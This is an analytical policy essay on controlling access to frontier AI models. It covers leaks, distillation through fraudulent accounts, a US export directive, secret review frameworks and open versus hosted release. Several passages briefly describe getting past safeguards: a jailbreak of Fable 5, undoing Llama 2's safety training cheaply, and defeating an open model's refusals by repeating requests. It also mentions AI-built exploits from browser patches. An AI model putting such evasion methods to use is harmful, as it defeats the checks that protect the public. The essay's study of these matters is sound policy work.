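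Limiting the number of people with access also reduces the risk of a leak, but doesn't eliminate it. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The users reportedly got access through a contractor, but the same reasoning applies to contractors. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. With 3,000 such people, the chance of at least one leak is about 95 per cent. Cutting the number to 1,000 lowers that chance to 63 per cent, but takes a useful tool away from 2,000 defenders.

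### Claude's answers as training data

A customer can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids customers from distilling Claude to build competing models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

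| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it was trying to copy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, understanding images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, avoiding politically sensitive content |

None of the three had replied publicly or answered requests for comment when TechInformed covered the accusations.

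Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. The false accounts are easier to condemn than distillation itself, because they broke the rules however common distillation may be.

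Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and opened new ones when Anthropic closed old ones. It mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, some of whom were presumably ordinary programmers in countries that Anthropic does not serve.

The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account would have missed much of the activity or blocked many honest users. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of similar prompts aimed at one ability. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's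 release.

Closing an account stops further copying but does not remove what another model has already learned. DeepSeek and Moonshot both release open-weight models, so abilities copied from a hosted model could end up in files that anyone can download. Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. How much these three companies gained is less clear. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under 1 per cent of the total, but the number of exchanges alone does not show how much its models improved.

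Anthropic responded in part by tightening checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters had used these routes most. Genuine applicants therefore have to provide more evidence. Detection can also mistake legitimate research for misuse. A graduate student who tests Claude on 50,000 versions of one question, to see whether the wording changes its answers, produces much the same pattern as a company collecting training data.

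The company is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This may be hard, because a detailed explanation of how Claude reached an answer can help a rival train a model and also help a customer, such as an accountant looking for the mistake in a calculation.

Finally, Anthropic began sharing signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Pooled reports make it harder for a banned group to move to another supplier. They could also have helped against Storm-2139, which appears to have targeted several other AI services. But a false report could lead several companies to ban an innocent customer. A small translation agency that lost its Claude, GPT and Gemini accounts in the same week might have to close before anyone reviewed the mistake. Companies that pool reports should therefore record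 the evidence behind each one and give customers a way to appeal.

### Why the known cases give no failure rate

These cases show that vetting, monitoring and regional limits can fail, but not how often. Working that out would require knowing how many excluded people tried to get access and how many succeeded. Disclosures include only the successes that a company or journalist discovered and chose to publish.

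The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Large campaigns leave more evidence, and the people who used Mythos Preview were discovered after someone talked. A spy who bought one account, asked a few careful questions each day and told nobody could go unnoticed for years. A rise in reported cases could therefore mean either more intrusions or better detection.

Some suspected cases remain unresolved. In June 2026 an unnamed source told the news site Semafor that the US government suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) repeated the claim but treated it as unconfirmed. The evidence is too weak to count this as a breach, but omitting it might understate the problem.

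Developers could estimate some of what they miss by comparing two independent methods of detection. Suppose a search of stored requests finds 40 resold accounts, a separate investigation of payments finds 30, and 20 accounts appear on both lists. The payment investigation found half of the accounts that the search found. If it also found half of all resold accounts, the total is about 60, twice the 30 it found. The two methods together found 50, so about 10 remain hidden.

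Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works less well on people who are trying to hide. A careful reseller may escape both searches, so the true total would probably be higher than 60. The method also requires companies to keep records and, if two companies compare their lists, to share customer information.

Testing the system directly would give firmer numbers. A developer could hire people to apply for vetted access with invented companies, or publish decoy keys that give no access and measure how soon somebody tries them. If 7 of 100 invented companies passed, the developer would have a failure rate for that kind of deception. Honest applicants would wait slightly longer while staff reviewed the fakes, but that would be a small burden compared with stricter rules for everyone.

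## Government power over access, and the users left out

Until mid-2026, AI companies decided for themselves whom to exclude from their hosted models. In June the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, limited who could try OpenAI's, and set up a process for reviewing powerful models before release.

### The directive of 12 June

Three days after Claude Fable 5 was released to the public, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department, a kind of order that normally governs which goods and technologies may leave the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable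 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, but left older models such as Opus 4.8 running. The research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

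The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, for which it had received only verbal evidence. This was apparently the same weakness Amazon's researchers had found, which exposed flaws that weaker models could also find. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department.

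David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research.

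On the public evidence, Anthropic had the stronger argument. A jailbreak also works equally well for American and foreign criminals, so a ban based on nationality was an odd response to it. But officials may have had other reasons. Insurance Journal (2026) describes a wider fear in Washington that adversaries would steal the models' weights, perhaps with help from insiders. That fear would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's own staff, but not why it covered a schoolteacher in Lisbon who used Fable 5 to plan lessons.

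On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. Officials could examine a list of 100 organisations but not the general public.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for a "deemed export" (giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with the new classifier that Anthropic had trained in the meantime.

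### Checking nationality at scale

Anthropic already refused service in some countries, but a user's location does not establish their nationality. Someone connecting from Texas may be a Brazilian engineer, whom the directive excluded, and someone connecting from Berlin may be an American on holiday, whom it did not exclude. Photo ID often doesn't establish nationality either, because foreign residents can hold US driving licences and many Americans have no passport.

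Even a good automated check would make many mistakes on a product with that many users. Suppose 100 million people submit documents, 60 million of them foreign nationals, and the check is wrong 1 per cent of the time. It would admit 600,000 foreign nationals and lock out 400,000 Americans. A developer could tolerate such errors under a rule meant to reduce risk, but the directive covered "any foreign national", so each wrong admission could have been a breach.

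Many users also never log in to Claude. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have built a model into sales platforms, internal tools or agents that send requests automatically. An insurer in Chicago, for example, might use a model to summarise claims for a call centre in Manila. Anthropic would see only an American company's API key, so it would depend on the insurer to know every employee's nationality and block those not allowed to use the model. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to trace these indirect routes, including software that switches to the newest model automatically.

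Vetted access makes such a rule much easier to apply. An approved organisation has a named administrator and a limited number of seats, and it usually knows its employees' nationalities. To enforce the same rule on a public model, a developer would have to collect identity documents from every user in advance. Those documents would be a valuable target for thieves, and people with private questions, such as a woman asking about a pregnancy she has told nobody about, could no longer use the model anonymously.

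### The executive order and GPT-5.6 Sol

Ten days before the directive, Trump signed an executive order in which he appeared to promise a lighter approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

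The order also says that nothing in the section on reviews authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new act of Congress. But the clause limits only that section, so it did not protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department, which relied on export controls, a separate power.

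The new policy affected OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol, announced on 26 June. OpenAI had planned a general launch but, at the government's request, began with roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI described this more mildly, as a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It also objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", arguing that the process kept the best tools from users and businesses.

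OpenAI had judged that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, but acknowledged that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen risks. A short preview is a sensible way to look for these. The need for officials to approve individual customers is less clear, since OpenAI already vetted users for its cyber models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without a law or any oversight.

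Some of the president's allies objected too. Sacks, who had called Anthropic reckless two weeks earlier, warned that limiting access to American models could undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to win approval, apparently not even the administration. Developers that don't know the standard can't test their models against it before launch, so they can only wait to hear from the government.

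The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Quartz (2026) reports that it followed the administration's approval.

### Gold Eagle and an unpublished framework

In mid-July CNBC reported that the White House was taking over decisions about who could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said a new programme called Gold Eagle would approve the companies' lists of partners. Those lists included the members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

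A White House official denied this, saying that the government did not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The executive order partly supports the denial, because its provision for a clearinghouse covers coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and does not mention access lists. But the order separately invites developers to choose partners together with the government, and OpenAI had just done so under pressure. The companies may have been legally free to refuse, but after Anthropic's experience in June a refusal would have looked risky.

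The administration finished its review framework by 1 August and kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defined neither clearly. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The framework excluded open models, so a company that published its model's weights would avoid the review, but it could not take the model back if officials later found a danger.

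Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) reports that officials had shown it to selected companies but had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. There is a good case for keeping the cyber tests classified, since a hostile state could learn from them what American officials fear most, but that reason hardly applies to the definition of a trusted partner or the deadline for a decision.

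### China's draft export controls

China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on 16 October on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It would also exempt technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

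The draft restricts where a model runs more than who uses it. The controls would not apply if a Brazilian bank sent requests to a Chinese developer's servers in Shanghai, but they would apply if the developer installed a restricted model in a data centre in São Paulo. A foreign hacker could therefore still use the model through an API, but the developer could close the account, and keeping the weights in China would make them harder for foreign rivals to copy. The American directive of June, by contrast, cut off foreign users even though the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

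The draft changes nothing for models that people have already downloaded. The simplified licence for future open-source exports could matter more, because it would let officials delay a release. It is impossible to judge from a draft how often they would do so.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June | Anthropic needs no export licence for these models |
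| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Developers may submit models for review; the order creates no permit system |
| US review framework | Complete since August, still secret in mid-October | Companies outside the briefings cannot see what it asks for |
| US role in Anthropic's Specialized Access | In operation | Officials help to review each new organisation |
| China's list of 23 technologies | Draft | Exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect |

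ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports the registration duty. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (13 October 2026) said it remained unclear which models the US framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

A new task force may change the American arrangements. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that was to consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious groups. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents. Its 120-day period ends in February 2027.

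The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the review process "voluntary" in name only. That description fits June and early July well, but it is harder to test for later models because the companies and the government do not have to disclose delays they agreed to privately.

### Who should get early access

The companies' choices of who got access had drawn criticism before the government stepped in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to the best models, which two AI companies control. Because these companies earn money from the customers they choose, they have a business reason to favour large buyers as well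 as a safety reason to refuse risky ones.

A small firm can lose work even if its own systems are safe. Suppose two firms bid to test a bank's website, and the larger one can offer to search it with Mythos 5.2. The smaller firm may have better testers but still lose the contract, along with the recent client reference that would have helped it qualify next year. An independent researcher can get less access than a firm, since Anthropic admits individuals only to Defense Access and OpenAI admits them only to Blue.

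Foreign organisations can also lose access through decisions they had no part in. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the directive took it away within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that a "trusted partners" scheme, which the G7 countries discussed that month, would deepen fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, writes that such reversals make it harder for the United States to sell its AI abroad. Some foreign customers may turn to Chinese models instead.

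Defenders of selective access reply that some organisations have to get access before others. If a developer can vet only 100 organisations before a rival releases a similar model, it should pick those where a successful attack would hurt the most people. Anthropic reasoned this way when it chose operators of power and water systems whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. A power company that uses early access to repair its control system protects customers who will never use Claude, while a dental clinic would mainly protect its own patients.

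This is a strong argument for a short head start, but the number of people affected isn't all that matters. A national bank may already employ 80 testers and find most of its flaws without Mythos, while a rural hospital with one technician might gain more from the same access. A volunteer may maintain a small piece of code that thousands of companies use. The executive order reflects part of this concern, since it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

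The argument also weakens with time. Access to a hosted model is limited mainly by computing power, staff to vet applicants and the risk that each new user brings, so it is not scarce in the way vaccine doses are. A developer can ease the first two limits by spending money. After a few months, it should therefore be able to explain an exclusion by the applicant's own risk rather than by the length of the queue.

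### Anthropic's reasons and OpenAI's criteria

Anthropic publishes its grounds for refusal, which makes its decisions easier to challenge than if those grounds were secret. One ground is the risk that a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, but the guide does not say which countries Anthropic considers too risky or how much the rest of an application can offset that risk. The concern is reasonable, but foreign customers could fairly raise the same concern about the United States, which had just compelled Anthropic to cut them off.

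OpenAI's stated aim of "clear, objective criteria" would help most with ordinary applications. If applicants must be 18, show an ID and own a physical security key, they know exactly what to do, and two reviewers should reach the same decision. Published rules also make it harder to favour a large customer quietly. But objective rules can still be unfair. For example, a required professional certificate would cost a security consultant in London much less, relative to her income, than a student in Nairobi who has found serious flaws without one.

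Fraudsters can also learn from exact rules what to forge. This matters little for basic defensive work but a great deal for a tier where the model writes working attacks, so developers probably need some judgement there. A fair compromise would be to use fixed rules for the lower tiers and for companies to give written reasons whenever they use their judgement to refuse someone access to the top tier.

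### Appeals, an independent body or a statute

An appeal inside the company would be the quickest reform to introduce. Anthropic already lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, which gives them a chance to submit better evidence, but in an appeal the company would check whether it had misjudged the original evidence. A reviewer who took no part in the first decision could catch simple mistakes, such as confusing two firms with similar names. But the reviewer would still work for the company and could do nothing about a government order.

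Shevlane's 2022 paper on structured access proposed that governments or independent bodies regulate how developers use their power over access. An independent body might take a random sample of refusals and check whether small or foreign firms are refused more often than large American ones with equally good evidence. It could also read confidential reports that a company would not show the applicant. Finding staff would be difficult, because many people who can judge a penetration tester's work already work for AI companies, their customers or rival testing firms.

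Government orders need a statutory process. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants this done under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. In its article's example, secrecy could let a president treat one political party as a trusted partner before an election and deny the other party early access.

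Under such a law, the Commerce Department might have had to give Anthropic its evidence in writing on 12 June. If the emergency power lasted 14 days, officials would also have had to justify a renewal on 26 June, four days before they lifted the controls. The law could have shortened a mistaken shutdown, although it would not have prevented one.

Court review alone would often come too late. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in February and was still unresolved in November, whereas it replaced Fable 5 with a new version after about three months. Unless a judge grants emergency relief, a developer could win its case over a model it no longer sells. A statute would therefore need short deadlines for the courts as well as for officials.

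These proposals mostly protect developers from the government. A law that let only Anthropic challenge an order would do little for the six-person penetration-testing firm, even if the order cut off the firm's access. The firm would need a right to written reasons from whoever excluded it and to a decision within days, because a client who wants a test this month will not wait for an appeal.

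## Restricted access compared with open release and general API access

A penetration-testing firm or an attacker that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can download an open-weight model instead. The value of a restriction therefore depends on what other models people can get, as well as on what the developer can do once a model is in use.

### Four arrangements and five tests

The table compares four ways to release a model. Vetted access here covers only hosted models, because developers have little control over a model after a gated download such as LLaMA's.

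| | Unrestricted open weights | Open weights under a restrictive licence | General API access | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer see misuse? | Only if the results become public | Only if the results become public | Often, if it stores and searches requests | Often, and it knows whose account sent them |
| Can it withdraw access? | No | On paper only | Yes, but a banned user may open another account | Yes, and a banned user must pass vetting again |
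| Can users remove the safeguards? | Yes | Yes, though the licence may forbid it | No, but jailbreaks can get round them | No, but the developer has already loosened some |
| Who can study the model? | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone whose work the licence permits | Anyone with an account, through its answers | Approved users, through its answers |
| Who bears the cost? | Users pay for computing, and victims for misuse nobody stops | The same, and careful companies pay lawyers | The developer pays for servers and monitoring, and honest users lose time to mistaken blocks | The developer also pays for vetting, and honest applicants wait or go without |

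The first two columns are nearly the same because a licence that courts have hardly tested mainly changes what honest companies do. Removing safeguards from a downloaded model is also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Some attackers don't even need to remove the safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got round this by repeating the request a few times.

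Open weights also let researchers change one part of a model, see how its behaviour changes and repeat the test years later. An API user sees only the model's outputs and may be unable to repeat a test because the developer has replaced the model.

Most people who use a large open-weight model pay a company to run it for them. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those low prices help criminals as well as students learning about security. The hosting company can monitor and ban its customers as any API provider can, but a banned customer can use the same model through another host.

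### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. Suppose fraudsters cheat 1,000 people a month with the tools they have, and 1,050 after a new model comes out. The model has added 50 victims a month, even if the fraudsters now use it for all 1,050. A full account would also subtract any frauds the model helps banks stop.

Counting only the harm a model adds avoids blaming it for harm that would have happened anyway, but each release changes the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises fraud by 5 per cent, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though fraud rises by 63 per cent in total.

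### The biology trial

The best way to measure marginal risk is to compare people who have a tool with similar people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

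From June to August 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. They got goals, safety training and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

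The main test was whether participants could complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed all three. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

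Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tasks were also easier than a real project, since nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together.

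Other limitations may have led the trial to understate the danger. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and they were novices, who may not notice when a model gives them a wrong DNA sequence. A trained biologist would catch more of its mistakes. The models are also about 18 months old, and their successors are much more capable. The trial is therefore fair evidence that releasing a mid-2025 model would not have given many beginners a virologist's skills, but it provides little evidence about experts or about the models of December 2026.

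### Sexual images made with open models

Making a fake nude picture of someone takes only a photograph and some software, whereas laboratory biology also takes manual skill, such as keeping cells alive. Solaiman and colleagues note that people have built simple apps on image models and used them to make sexual images without consent, with minors among both the users and the victims. The websites that San Francisco's city attorney sued in 2024 ran on modified open models. Making a convincing fake used to require skill with photo-editing software, so the first good open image models probably added a great deal of harm.

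These cases show that the abuse happens, but not how much of it comes from open models, because people can rarely tell from a picture which model made it. Hosted models can cause the same harm, as Grok did. But X could change Grok's behaviour for every user of its platform at once, while the city attorney had to pursue websites whose operators could not recall the models they had used.

Another open image model of the same quality would add little to this harm, since abusers already have one. A model that made convincing video from a single photograph could add much more. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore ask what its model does better than the ones already in circulation.

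### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting access to a model delays attackers only until an equally capable model is freely available. After that, attackers can use the other model, and the restriction mostly affects people who obey it. Estimates from late 2026 put this delay at a few months, depending on the ability measured and the method used.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured general ability. He took the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked up the first day a publicly available hosted model had reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores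 earlier with models they kept private.

The gap in cybersecurity looks wider. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it with an index of cybersecurity ability from the research group Epoch AI. In mid-October the best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give these scores in *The Epoch Brief* but caution that some come from only a few tests.

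Both estimates are measured back from the day of the calculation, so they grow until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and had grown to 93 by the day of the calculation. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so Epoch's gap was roughly four to six months at release. The gap at release matters more to defenders, because it is how long they had before attackers could download an equal model.

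AISI compares release dates directly. In July it found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December it reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi did about as well as Mythos at attacking three simulated networks. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, nearly five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

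A model can also be close behind in one respect and far behind in another. Raschka puts the earlier Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in general ability at release. But in a July study of cyberattack ability, it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models towards a public test, perhaps without meaning to, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

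### A six-to-seven-month lead

Suppose a developer gives defenders a model that finds software flaws, and an equally capable open-weight model appears six to seven months later. A bank that needs three months to find and patch its flaws has three to four months to spare. A rural hospital that needs nine months is exposed for two to three months, because attackers can use the open-weight model to look for flaws it has not yet fixed. If the open-weight model appears after only five months, the bank has two months to spare and the hospital is exposed for four.

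Defenders who get access later also have a shorter head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April, but most other organisations could not apply for a model of that class until October. By then, GLM-5.3, which scores only slightly lower on Epoch's index, had been public for more than a month. A hospital approved in October therefore had no head start over attackers using a model at GLM-5.3's level.

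In the example, attackers have to find each flaw themselves, but they can also learn where a flaw is from a published fix. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes for Firefox that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the team could not do the same to Chrome, though a stronger model might.

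Stronger models can already build exploits from patches to other software. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each of these attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

The hospital may therefore be in danger from the day a software maker publishes a fix, months before an open-weight model could find the same flaw unaided. A head start that produces thousands of fixes also gives attackers thousands of clues, which are most useful against organisations that install updates slowly. Early access works best for makers of widely used software who can send repairs to all users quickly. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes one such case, the Firefox repairs made with Mythos Preview.

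### The case for open release

When a model's weights are public, its developer cannot control who tests it. Anyone can test GLM-5.3 without permission, whereas Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. AISI warns about the risks of open-weight models but also notes that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights.

Open weights also let people keep control of their data and tools. A clinic can keep its patients' records in-house. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, every customer lost it at once, but a company running an open-weight model on its own computers would have carried on working.

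Open release also promotes competition. A small company can build on an open-weight model without asking a potential rival for an account, and hosts that offer the same model have to compete on price. Toh and Jain add that people can adapt such models to languages and subjects that large developers neglect. Evidence of the economic benefit is mostly indirect. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite a study predicting that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent to national incomes in the long run, but they concede that few studies cover open-weight AI models.

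Some supporters of open release argue that open models make people safer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of hacking ability, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of great damage. Then "Black October" brought a wave of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software such as PHP and GitLab, along with a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was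 I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and expected an expensive period of repairs rather than a collapse.

So far, the evidence fits Lambert's view better than it fits predictions of immediate disaster. The rise in disclosed flaws is partly good news, because it means defenders are finding them. Britain's cyber-defence agency also found in November that attackers using AI, some of it open-weight, had become faster but were not doing anything new. But a few months without a disaster is a short record, and faster attacks can still ruin a small company that has nobody to install its updates.

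### The case for restriction

Developers can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, but they cannot recall published weights. This difference matters most when the model's danger is uncertain. Even the results of a careful trial with 153 people did not rule out a doubling of the odds of success in biology, and developers usually have less time and weaker evidence when they decide whether to release a model.

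Hosting also lets a developer repair safeguards for every user at once, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version and hope people switch to it, and attackers would keep using the old one.

Stored requests also help investigators, as they did when Anthropic traced the spies it linked to the Chinese state. If the spies had run an open-weight model on their own machines, investigators would have had to rely on traces left in the victims' networks.

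Releasing a model to everyone on the same day does not benefit everyone equally. The Next Web contrasts Delangue's view with that of Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Giving defenders early access can offset some of that disadvantage, as it did for Firefox.

Restriction can also cause irreversible harm. A security team that waits three months for approval may suffer a break-in that the model would have prevented. The risk of such harm is easiest to justify for the few models that are clearly stronger than anything people can download. Restricting a model that only matches those already available prevents little harm, so the benefits of openness should usually take priority.

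### Matching openness to tested risk

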